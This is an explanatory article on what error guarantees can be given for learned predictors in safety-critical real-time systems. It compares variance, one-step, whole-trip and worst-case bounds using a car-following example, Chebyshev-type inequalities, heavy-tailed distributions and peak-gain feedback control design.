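# Worst-case and variance guarantees for machine learning in safety-critical real-time systems

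## What can be promised about the errors of a learned predictor?

Worst-case and variance guarantees describe how wrong a learned predictor can be. A learned predictor is a component, now usually a neural network, that engineers fit to recorded data to estimate something a machine needs, such as the machine's position or the next movement of a nearby car. The prediction error is the difference between the predictor's output and the true value. A variance guarantee limits the average squared distance of the error from its mean; the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ. A worst-case guarantee limits the largest error that can occur anywhere in a stated set of conditions. The choice between them matters in cars, aircraft and robots, which act on predictions many times a second and can injure people when a prediction is badly wrong.

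### A predictor inside a feedback loop

Most such machines run a feedback loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, the predictor turns the measurements into an estimate, a controller picks an action based on that estimate, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a study of controllers that rely on learned vision, locates the difficulty in the estimate, which differs from the true state by an unknown error that depends on the state. A controller that treats the estimate as exact can violate its safety constraint. The error also affects later time steps, because the resulting action moves the machine somewhere new.

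These loops are real-time systems, in which an output is useful only if it arrives before a deadline. *RTGPU* (2025), on real-time computing with graphics processors, sorts deadlines by the consequences of missing them. A missed soft deadline lowers quality, as in video streaming. The system discards a result that misses a firm deadline, and a missed hard deadline can be catastrophic, as in flight control. Su et al. (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trace delays to slow sensors, congested networks and overloaded processors, and note that a delay makes the perceived surroundings differ from the real ones. This difference causes prediction errors. For example, if two cars are closing at 5 metres per second, a measurement of the distance between them that was exact a tenth of a second ago is now half a metre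 out. Computing time in autonomous driving also varies widely with the scene, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), so a crowded junction may delay a prediction as well as make it harder.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a National Academies committee of US experts, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Its examples include adaptive cruise control and collision avoidance. The report compares the 97 percent accuracy of the best image classifier at the end of 2024 with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly demand of a safety-critical system. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts images, whereas safety standards normally count failures per hour of operation, and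 a well-built system can survive many misread images. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case (reported in Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

### Why training controls an average

Training adjusts the parameters of a predictor, often millions of them, to make a loss function small. For a quantity such as a position, the usual loss is the mean squared error over N examples,

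(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N,

where each e is one prediction error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight: a single error of 2 m adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 0.2 m. But this only fixes a rate of exchange between large and small errors, and puts no ceiling on any of them. A large error in a rare situation can survive training if removing it would cost enough accuracy in common situations. The National Academies describe this trade as a normal feature of statistical learning, and warn that error rates rise when the rare situations become more common.

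The usual tests can also miss large errors. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) lists three widely used measures for predictors of vehicle movement. Two average over the time steps of the predicted path, and the third uses only its last point, so none records the largest error along the path. Developers can give large errors more weight in training. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor whenever the error passes a threshold, on the grounds that large errors undermine timely intervention. But the training target is still an average, so a predictor can score well on it while making a few very large errors.

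### Two predictors with the same variance

In a simple example, one car follows another, and ten times a second a learned predictor estimates where the car in front will be at the next time step. Its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The follower keeps a safety margin of 1.2 m, or six standard deviations, beyond the gap it would need if every prediction were exact. An exceedance is a time step at which the error is larger than this margin. It need not cause a collision, since the car in front may be farther away than predicted. An hour of driving contains 36,000 predictions.

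Suppose two manufacturers each offer a predictor with this standard deviation. The first is always wrong by 0.2 m, sometimes too far forward and sometimes too far back. The second is exactly right 99 times in 100 and otherwise wrong by 2 m in one direction or the other. Both have a variance and a mean squared error of 0.04 square metres, but the first predictor's error never comes near the margin, while the second's exceeds it 360 times an hour on average.

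The 0.2 m in this example is the spread of actual errors, the differences between predictions and true positions. Many predictors also output their own estimate of uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with this spread. For example, a deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, each of which outputs an estimate and a variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the ensemble's uncertainty at a given input is the average of those variances plus the variance of the estimates. This calculation doesn't use the true position, so if all the networks have learned the same mistake, their estimates agree and the second term is small even though the error is large.

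A predictor's reported uncertainty becomes informative about its errors once it is calibrated, meaning that statements given a 99 percent probability turn out true 99 percent of the time in actual use. Calibration is hard to maintain when conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets and found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly but understated how large the errors were. Intervals from tree-based models stopped widening once the inputs left the training range.

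### Four promises

The weakest promise is a bound on the mean squared error, or on the variance, which is the same thing when the errors average zero. Basing this promise on test data assumes that situations will occur on the road in the same proportions as in the test set. Theory can allow for the limited sample size, but the National Academies remark that the assumptions behind such guarantees fail in practice. Even where they hold, estimating an average precisely takes a lot of data. In an example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), testers would need 26,393 independent images to estimate the average miss rate of a detector of airport no-entry signs to within 0.012, with at most one chance in a thousand of being wrong. A fresh, representative sample refutes the promise if its average is clearly above the bound, but a single error of 2 m is not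 evidence against it.

A stronger kind of promise concerns the size of the error at one step:

P(|e| ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α.

Here b is the bound and α the small probability of exceeding it. For the following car, the promise might be that the next error stays within 1.2 m with probability 99.99 percent. It does not limit the size of the errors that exceed the bound. Conformal prediction is a common way to obtain such a promise. It measures errors on calibration data (held-out examples) and picks a value that exceeds all but a fraction α of them, with a small correction for the sample size. According to *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), the method requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does require the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

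Counting how often a one-step promise fails can refute it. Lawal and colleagues measured the coverage of prediction intervals, meaning how often they contained the true value, against a target of 95 percent. When test cases came from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods reached at least 94.6 percent on every dataset. Under the most severe changes, such as air temperatures above any in the training data or a new type of engine fault, mean coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The promise is also an average over situations, so it may hold overall but fail on wet roads at night.

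A "bound" is often only a promise of this one-step kind. *VISION-SLS* (2026), on vision-based control, uses a constant perception error bound that covered 99.8 percent of the errors along a trajectory. That may be adequate for its purpose, but it is not a maximum. At ten predictions a second, the error would exceed it once every 50 seconds on average.

Passengers care about trips more than steps, which suggests a third promise: with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within b at every step from departure to arrival. A crude way to guarantee this is to add up the per-step probabilities of exceeding b. Keeping the chance of any exceedance in an hour to 1 percent then requires a chance of at most one in 3.6 million at each of the 36,000 steps. The sum is a valid upper bound however the errors depend on one another, but it overstates the risk when exceedances cluster, because a cluster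 spoils only one trip.

In other cases, clumped errors can do harm. The system in Pai's example confirms a sign when the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If misses were independent, a detector that misses one image in ten would fail to confirm the sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are not independent, so engineers may use the independence assumption to set the requirement but not to verify that it is met. In the extreme case, where glare spoils either all twelve images or none, the system would fail to confirm the sign in one operation in ten.

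Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, deal with dependence by treating an entire run as a single example. They record the largest error in each of M calibration runs, sort these errors from smallest to largest, and set b to the one at rank (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way. The method instead assumes that the calibration runs and the future run are exchangeable, which in practice means the same controller in the same mix of conditions. Engineers also need to know the true state during calibration and make an assumption about how fast errors can grow between measurements. A 99 percent guarantee is not refuted by a single run whose error exceeds b, but it would be by ten such runs in a hundred.

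The strongest promise is a worst-case bound, also called a uniform bound, which means that the size of the error never exceeds b anywhere in the operating domain, the conditions in which the system's designers permit it to work. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) argues that feedback control needs bounds at every point and proves such a bound for a learned map from camera images to positions. The proof assumes that nearby positions produce similar images and similar images come from nearby positions, that the noise in the training measurements has a known limit, and that the training data cover the region densely. The bound no longer applies if the machine leaves that region. The guarantee is still probabilistic, but only over the collection of the training data. With high probability, the data yield a map that obeys the bound everywhere in the region on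 every later trip.

A single error above b inside the domain refutes a worst-case bound, but finding no such error in testing does not prove the bound, since no test covers every condition. In practice, the machine must also detect whether it is still inside its domain, and the National Academies note that a detector that relies on a learned component will make errors of its own.

For the same b and α, a worst-case bound implies the whole-trip promise for any trip that stays inside the operating domain, and the whole-trip promise implies the one-step promise. A variance bound implies a loose one-step bound through Chebyshev's inequality, but a one-step bound alone does not limit the variance, because the rare errors beyond b may be of any size.

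Whether a promise distinguishes the two car-following predictors depends on its form. Both satisfy the same variance bound and a one-step promise of 0.2 m at 99 percent. At that level the dangerous predictor even looks better, since 99 percent of its errors are zero. A whole-trip promise at the 1.2 m margin separates the two if the lapses are spread over many trips. If the lapses all fall on the one trip in a hundred that runs into fog, the dangerous predictor passes that promise at 99 percent too. Only the worst-case bound, 0.2 m for the first predictor and 2 m for the dangerous one, separates them however the lapses fall, but it also requires the most demanding assumptions. The remaining questions are which of these promises engineers can obtain for a learned predictor that steers a machine, and whether the machine needs the strongest of them.

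## How much does the variance leave open about large errors?

A limit on the variance also limits how often large errors can occur, but only weakly. Pafnuty Chebyshev published the general form of this bound on large errors in 1867.

### Chebyshev's inequality

Take an error e with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a margin of kσ. Whenever the size of e is at least kσ, its square is at least k²σ². If this happens with probability p, these cases alone contribute at least p × k²σ² to the average of e², and the other cases cannot contribute a negative amount. Since the average of e² is σ², p × k²σ² cannot exceed σ², and so

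P(|e| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k².

The same step works for the average of any nonnegative quantity, and this general form is called Markov's inequality. *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (2013) derives Chebyshev's result from it by taking e²/σ² as the quantity. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It also holds for a biased predictor if the mean squared error replaces σ².

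In the car-following example, the margin of 1.2 m is 6σ, so the bound is 1 in 36. With 36,000 predictions an hour, the variance allows an average of up to 1,000 exceedances an hour.

No smaller bound can be proved from the variance alone. Suppose a predictor is exactly right 35 times in 36 and otherwise wrong by 1.2 m, equally often in either direction. Its variance is 1.44/36 = 0.04 square metres, as in the example, and its error reaches the margin 1 time in 36. The dangerous predictor described earlier, with its rare errors of 2 m, attains the bound at 10σ. However, a predictor can attain the bound at only one margin. For any fixed distribution with a finite variance, the probability of exceeding kσ eventually falls faster than 1/k², but the variance does not determine how large k must be before this happens.

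For the following car, errors in one direction matter most, since the danger comes from predicting the car in front to be farther ahead than it is. The one-sided version of the bound, known as Cantelli's inequality, is

P(e ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

The one-sided bound comes from adding a constant t to the error, applying Markov's inequality to (e + t)², and choosing the t that makes the result smallest. At 6σ this gives 1 in 37, hardly an improvement on Chebyshev's 1 in 36. This bound can also be reached exactly, by a two-point distribution given in *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016). In the example, that distribution describes a predictor that places the car in front 1.2 m too far ahead once in 37 predictions and 3.3 cm too far back in the other 36. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, the one-sided bound drops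 to half of Chebyshev's, or 1 in 72, which still allows 500 such errors an hour.

### Three error distributions with the same variance

Predictors that are either perfect or badly wrong are extreme cases, so it helps to compare the Chebyshev limit with two smooth, bell-shaped distributions. One is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. The other is the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail: the probability of an error beyond x falls like a power of x, here 1/x³. The power is the tail index, α, and for a Student-t distribution it equals the degrees of freedom. When scaled to standard deviation σ, this distribution has

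P(|e| ≥ kσ) = (2/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)],

which is close to 0.42/k³ for large k. All the figures below are for σ = 0.2 m.

| Errors | Beyond 1σ | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 6σ (1.2 m) | Average exceedances at 6σ | Margin for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32% | 4.6% | 2 in a billion | 1 in 14,000 hours | 6.1σ (1.2 m) |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 18% | 4.1% | 1.9 in a thousand | 68 an hour | 750σ (150 m) |
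| Chebyshev limit | 100% | 25% | 1 in 36 | 1,000 an hour | 31,600σ (6.3 km) |

The average counts hold even if exceedances cluster in time, because averages add up regardless of dependence.

The Student-t predictor exceeds the 1.2 m margin about a million times as often as the Gaussian one, yet looks better in ordinary testing. It is within 0.2 m of the truth 82 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the Gaussian, and is also slightly more often within 0.4 m. Because the two predictors have the same variance, the one with more of its variance in rare large errors must have smaller errors the rest of the time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) lists an excess of values within one standard deviation as a sign of a fat tail. A developer who compares predictors by the share of errors below 0.4 m would therefore choose the more dangerous of the two. Whether learned predictors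 have tails like this has to be measured.

### How the margin grows as the target gets stricter

Suppose a designer accepts a probability ε that the error exceeds its margin at any one step. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of σ/√ε. For a Gaussian error, P(|e| ≥ kσ) is at most e^(−k²/2), so a margin of σ√(2 ln(1/ε)) is enough. When ε is one in a billion, this margin is 6.4σ, slightly more than the exact 6.1σ. For a power tail with exponent α, the margin grows in proportion to ε^(−1/α).

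The difference between these margins matters most at the low probabilities that safety engineers ask for. Tightening the target from one in a billion to one in ten billion adds 0.36σ, or about 7 cm, to the Gaussian margin. It multiplies the Student-t margin by 2.2 and the Chebyshev margin by 3.2. A designer who wants an average of one exceedance in a billion *hours* needs a probability of about 2.8 in 100 trillion at each step. The margin must then be 7.6σ (1.5 m) for Gaussian errors, about 25,000σ (5 km) for the Student-t errors, and 6 million σ (1,200 km) if only the variance is known.

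Some model predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan several steps ahead, set their margins this way. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) describes designs that tighten their safety limits with Chebyshev-type inequalities. These designs remain valid for any disturbance with a finite variance, but Ye and Tang consider them far more conservative than designs based on a known distribution. The extra conservatism may be tolerable if a 1 percent chance of exceedance is acceptable, since Chebyshev's margin is then 10σ, against 2.6σ for a Gaussian.

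Knowing more about the error distribution narrows the gap, but often not by enough. If the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality replaces 1/k² with 4/(9k²). The limit at 6σ falls to 1 in 81, but a probability of one in a billion still requires a margin of 21,000σ. Knowing the average fourth power of the error helps more. Dividing it by σ⁴ gives the kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and Markov's inequality then gives P(|e| ≥ kσ) ≤ kurtosis/k⁴. With a kurtosis of 3, the one-in-a-billion margin is 234σ, or 47 m, which is much shorter than 6.3 km but still useless for following a car. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, so the fourth-power bound gives no limit for that predictor.

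A physical limit on the error can reduce the largest of these margins. If the sensors have a range of 200 m and the software discards any prediction beyond it, no error can be 6.3 km. But the probability of an error of at least 1.2 m can still be as high as 1 in 36, because the predictor that reaches this probability never errs by more than 1.2 m.

### Measuring the variance

So far σ has been a known number, whereas engineers have to estimate it from test data. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, warn that putting estimates straight into Chebyshev's formula can give unreliable results if the estimates are poor. They build on a corrected version from 1984, which bounds the probability that the next error lies at least λ measured standard deviations from the measured mean. For N independent test errors, the corrected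 bound is at most

1/λ² + 1/N.

With an hour of test data (N = 36,000), the correction is negligible at 6σ. It matters at wider margins, where the exact version of the bound never falls below 1/(N + 1), however large λ becomes. This is because the next error is as likely as any of the N test errors to be the most extreme. Guaranteeing a probability of one in a billion this way therefore takes about a billion independent errors, or 28,000 hours of driving at ten predictions a second. In practice it would take more, since successive predictions are not independent.

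A short test may also fail to detect any variance. A predictor that is exact except for one prediction in a million, which is wrong by 200 m, has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the same as in the example. If the errors are independent, there is a 96 percent chance that none will occur in an hour of testing, in which case the measured variance is zero.

If the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite and the estimate has no true value to approach. Grouping the errors into bands that double in size (1 to 2 m, 2 to 4 m, 4 to 8 m and so on) shows why. From one band to the next, the squared error grows fourfold while the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^α. If α is 3, each band adds half as much to the variance as the one before, and the total is finite. If α is below 2, each band adds more than the one before (41 percent more at α = 1.5), and the total grows without limit.

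Real position errors have some maximum, so their variance is always finite, but it can still depend mainly on the largest possible errors, which are the least likely to appear in a test. For example, if errors follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5 up to a distant cut-off, doubling the cut-off raises the variance by roughly 41 percent. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) describes infinite variance in practical terms, as a sample variance that fluctuates wildly from one sample to the next. It illustrates the cause with draws from a power-law distribution with a tail index of 0.5, where a single observation makes up much of the total.

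The variance is hard to measure even for the Student-t errors in the table, whose variance is finite. Their squares have a tail index of only 1.5, so the random error in the measured variance shrinks like one over the cube root of the number of examples, instead of the usual square root. Cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for Gaussian errors. If the errors are independent, about 7 percent of hours contain an error above 12 m, which by itself raises that hour's measured variance by a tenth. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, handles this problem by using the kurtosis, which determines how much a squared error varies, but this doesn't help when the kurtosis is infinite, as it is here.

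In the car-following example, an hour of data would usually be enough to estimate the Student-t predictor's σ to within several percent, so Taleb's conclusion that standard deviations are unusable under fat tails, even where they exist, is too strong for this case. The greater problem is that we can infer so little about errors beyond 6σ, even from an accurate σ.

An erratic sample variance doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, either. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) makes this objection to claims about stock prices. It applies common estimates of the tail index to 10,000 draws from a distribution whose tail falls exponentially, and gets values that would normally indicate a very heavy tail. The same ambiguity affects extreme value methods, which extrapolate from the largest errors in a sample.

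### Why the central limit theorem does not settle the matter

A common reason for treating errors as Gaussian is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities with the same finite-variance distribution is approximately Gaussian. The theorem applies to the average error over a long test, but not to the next individual error, whose distribution stays the same however much data engineers collect.

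A finite variance can be enough for a strong guarantee on an estimated mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reviews ways to estimate a mean from n independent values, assuming only that the variance is finite. For the ordinary average, the error guaranteed with probability 1 − δ is σ/√(nδ), which grows as quickly as Chebyshev's margin as δ shrinks. Median-of-means instead splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of these averages, so a few extreme values affect only a few groups and hardly move the median. Its guaranteed error is σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n), which grows as slowly as in the Gaussian case.

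With an hour of independent errors from the car-following predictor and δ set to one in a billion, the guarantee is 33 m for the ordinary average and less than 3 cm for median-of-means. Engineers could therefore use median-of-means to establish almost beyond doubt that the predictor's average error is within 3 cm of zero. The next error could still be 2 m, because the method of estimation doesn't change the predictor's errors.

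The central limit theorem could apply to each individual error if that error is the sum of many small, independent influences, such as sensor noise, blur and rounding. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues point out that if the influences are merely uncorrelated, meaning that there is no linear relationship between them, their sum may follow any distribution with the right mean and variance, including the two-point distributions that attain Chebyshev's and Cantelli's bounds. Fog or glare could plausibly make the influences dependent, since it degrades many parts of an image at once.

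Even independent terms don't guarantee a Gaussian tail at 6σ. Taleb notes that when the terms of a sum have heavy tails but finite variance, only the centre of the sum's distribution becomes Gaussian, out to about √(n log n) for n terms. That is roughly 2 standard deviations of the sum for a hundred terms and still less than 4 for a million. Farther out, a large sum most likely comes from one very large term, which Ye and Tang call the one-big-jump principle. For a sum of 100 independent Student-t terms with 3 degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding six of the sum's own standard deviations is roughly 2 in 10,000. This is about a tenth of the probability for a single term, but 100,000 times the Gaussian value.

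### When the errors really are Gaussian

The best argument for the variance is that these difficulties don't matter if engineers know that the errors are Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has one free parameter, σ, so the variance determines the probability of an error of any size. Errors would then exceed a margin of 1.2 m once in 14,000 hours, and reducing σ would be an excellent way to make the car safer. The same would be true of any other distribution with a known shape, including the Student-t. In each case, most of the guarantee comes from knowing the shape.

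The shape of an error distribution is hard to know far from its centre. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) discusses the convention in particle physics of announcing a discovery only when a result lies five standard deviations from what chance would produce. Statisticians who hear of the rule doubt that assumed distributions describe reality that far out. According to the paper, physicists often have good reason to expect event counts to follow a Poisson distribution, but the criticism may be valid for systematic errors. There is no comparable theory for the errors of a learned predictor. Testing cannot easily confirm the Gaussian model at 6σ either, because the model predicts only one error beyond 6σ in 14,000 hours.

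Refuting the model is much easier. Taleb's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event. Such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a Gaussian, but 1 in 203 under a Student-t distribution with the same scale and 2 degrees of freedom. By Taleb's calculation, someone who was 99.9999 percent sure of the Gaussian before the event should afterwards give the Gaussian a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵.

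Taleb also suggests rejecting the Gaussian after any event beyond 4 or 5 standard deviations (σ), but this rule needs adjusting for a system that makes ten predictions a second. At that rate, Gaussian errors would exceed 4σ about twice an hour and 5σ about once in 48 hours. A 6σ error within the first few hours of testing would still be strong evidence against a Gaussian distribution.

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) examines a claim by the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who said in August 2007 that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily losses were Gaussian, one such loss would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. With a power tail, it is far more likely. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom produces a 25σ loss about once in 300 years of trading, though several in a row would remain very unlikely if the days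 were independent. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that even a probability a hundred orders of magnitude higher would make no practical difference, but the Student-t distribution raises the probability by far more than that. For the car-following predictor, 25σ is an error of 5 m, and at 36,000 predictions an hour the same distribution produces one about every hour.

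## What does a feedback loop do with a large error?

The exceedance counts so far compare each prediction error with the safety margin separately. But a collision depends on the gap between the cars, and that gap depends on many past errors because the follower acted on each of them. Depending on the feedback loop, the effect of an error may fade within a few seconds or grow until the machine is out of control.

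### From prediction errors to the gap

Let x(k) be the deviation of the gap from its desired length at time step k. At each step the follower corrects a tenth of the deviation that it perceives. A prediction error of 1 m shifts the perceived deviation by 1 m, and so puts the follower 10 cm away from where it should be. If e(k) stands for this misplaced movement, which is a tenth of the prediction error, then

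x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + e(k).

The equation leaves out the follower's momentum and all disturbances other than prediction errors.

Suppose the predictor has a worst-case bound of 1.2 m, so that e is never larger than 0.12 m. If the deviation is at most 1.2 m at one step, then at the next step it is at most 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.12 = 1.2 m. A deviation that starts within 1.2 m therefore stays within 1.2 m. This holds however often the errors occur and whether or not they are related, even if an adversary chooses them. The bound can't be improved, because a constant e of 0.12 m pushes the deviation towards 1.2 m and gets it nine-tenths of the way there in 2.2 seconds.

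A variance bound limits how often the deviation can exceed the margin. If the errors are independent with mean zero and e has variance s², the variance V of the deviation settles at s²/0.19, the solution of V = 0.81V + s². The predictor in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so s is 2 cm and the deviation has a standard deviation of 4.6 cm. The margin of 1.2 m is then 26 standard deviations, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the deviation exceeds it in at most 1 step in 684, or 53 steps an hour. The limit is weaker if the errors are not independent. For example, if the error stays constant throughout each trip and varies only between trips, the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the limit returns to 1 step in 36.

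### Peak gain and tubes

The bound on the deviation is ten times the bound on e, and this factor of 10 is the loop's peak gain. The peak of a signal is the largest size it ever reaches, and the peak gain (or peak-to-peak gain) is the largest possible ratio of the output's peak to the input's peak. For a linear loop, it follows from the impulse response h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, which is the series of deviations that a single error of size one leaves behind. The deviation at any time is a sum of past errors weighted by these numbers, so the peak gain is

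|h(0)| + |h(1)| + |h(2)| + …

In the example, this sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Engineers call it the ℓ1 norm of the loop. The worst errors have signs that make every term add to the total. For the following car, these errors all have the same sign, but in a loop that overshoots and swings back, their signs change with the swings.

Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, posed the corresponding design problem of choosing the controller that minimises the largest output when the disturbance is bounded but otherwise arbitrary. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) describes this peak criterion as the natural one for constraints that a system must never violate, and also as the least forgiving, because later good behaviour cannot make up for one bad step. Good behaviour can make up for a bad step when the criterion is an average.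 For example, a single 2 m deviation in an hour of driving adds about 0.0001 square metres to the mean squared deviation.

Robust model predictive control uses the same arithmetic. In the standard method, as Ye and Tang describe it, the planner computes a nominal trajectory that ignores disturbances, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the machine back towards it. The planner then computes the set of all deviations that disturbances could have caused after each step, which requires the disturbances to be bounded. These sets form a tube around the nominal trajectory, and the planner keeps the whole tube away from obstacles. For the following car, the tube extends 12 cm to either side after one step, 23 cm after two and 78 cm after ten, and approaches 1.2 m.

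A tube's width can vary over time. *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (2025) plans with a simplified model of a complicated machine and treats the difference between the simplified and full models as a prediction error. It bounds this error with a one-variable equation, solved alongside the plan, that depends on the planned inputs and states. The tube therefore widens during demanding manoeuvres and narrows afterwards.

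Nonlinear machines can have a similar guarantee. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) consider a robot whose controller uses a learned model of forces such as the air cushion under a landing drone. They prove that the distance between the robot and its desired path shrinks to within a constant times the learned model's largest error. The constant depends on the robot's inertia and the controller's settings. In their simulations, they replace the unknown largest error with the largest standard deviation the model predicts along the path for the drone, and with half of that for a pendulum. A Gaussian error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time, so this substitute is well below the maximum error that the theorem requires.

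### Designing for an average, for energy or for a peak

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) compares control theory's separate design methods for these different aims. The most familiar, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise and minimises the long-run average of a cost that penalises squared deviations and squared control effort. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. H-infinity control replaces the average with a worst case over all disturbances of limited energy (the sum of squares over time). ℓ1 control minimises the peak gain.

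| Method | Assumption about e | What it limits | Gain from e to x in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | Independent Gaussian errors | Average squared deviation | 2.3 (ratio of standard deviations) |
| H-infinity | Limited energy, any pattern | Energy of the deviation | 10 (ratio of root-mean-square values) |
| ℓ1 | Limited size, any pattern | Largest deviation | 10 (ratio of peaks) |

H-infinity control is a worst-case method that limits the total energy of the deviation rather than its largest value. If e has a size of 0.12 m at every step for an hour and the H-infinity gain is 10, all of the permitted energy could in principle fall on one step, so the gain by itself would allow a deviation of 228 m. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) also considers an energy-to-peak gain, which limits the largest deviation in terms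 of the total energy of the errors. In the example this gain is 2.3, which limits the deviation to 52 m, compared with 1.2 m from the peak gain. An energy-to-peak gain suits a short burst of errors better than a persistent error, whose energy grows for as long as the trip lasts.

The last two gains in the table are equal because every error pushes the following car in one direction and then fades. In general, as Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, put it, the ℓ1 norm determines a system's peak gain and the H-infinity norm its root-mean-square gain, and the two can differ. The H-infinity norm is also the largest factor by which the system amplifies a steady sine wave of any frequency. Consider a filter with input u and output y:

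y(k) = 0.9y(k−1) + u(k−1) − 0.9u(k).

One filter with a single state variable passes sine waves of every frequency at their original size, so its H-infinity norm is 1. Its impulse response is −0.9, 0.19, 0.171 and so on, and the absolute values add up to 2.8. An input that never exceeds 1 m in either direction can therefore produce an output close to 2.8 m. *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) proves that the peak gain is never more than 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm, where n is the number of state variables. With one state variable the limit is 3, which this filter nearly reaches, but with ten it is 21. An engineer who knows only the H-infinity norm of a simple loop can still guarantee a limit on the peak output, but must allow a wider margin.

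Risk-sensitive control connects LQG to H-infinity. It minimises

(2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)],

where C is the total quadratic cost of a run, E denotes the expected value and θ > 0 sets the aversion to bad runs. For small θ this is approximately the mean of C plus θ/4 times its variance, so letting θ shrink to zero gives back LQG. As θ grows, the costliest runs dominate the expectation. For long runs with Gaussian errors, the criterion stops being finite when θ reaches 1/(s²γ²), where γ is the H-infinity norm. With the squared deviation as the cost in the car-following example, this is 1/(0.02² × 10²) = 25 per square metre. A designer who raises θ as far as any controller allows therefore ends up with the controller that has the smallest H-infinity norm. However, the bridge depends on light tails. For errors with a power-law tail, such as the Student-t errors described earlier, the expectation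 is infinite for every positive θ, and the criterion can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one.

### An optimal average with almost no margin

Minimising an expected squared cost can also leave a loop fragile, which engineers measure by stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which an actuator's strength can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the amount of unexpected delay the loop tolerates, in degrees of a cycle. By the 1970s, control theorists had proved that controllers designed to minimise a quadratic cost have generous margins if they can measure the whole state exactly. For instance, they remain stable if an actuator has half its expected effect.

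Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margins remain guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. His counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor, in which some choices of the cost function and noise level make the optimal controller's margins arbitrarily small.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the margins for a version of Doyle's system that acts ten times a second. The optimal controller remains stable only while the actuator's strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its modelled value, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. They then searched for a controller by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to increase a reward, here the negative of the LQG cost. The best controller from 30,000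 random starting points had an LQG cost 8.3 percent above the optimum and was nearly as fragile, with a gain margin from 0.9633 to 1.0109. Training on the average cost produced the same weakness even though no one had chosen a Kalman filter. Venkataraman and Seiler obtained larger margins by disturbing the actuator at random during training, but this reduced performance somewhat.

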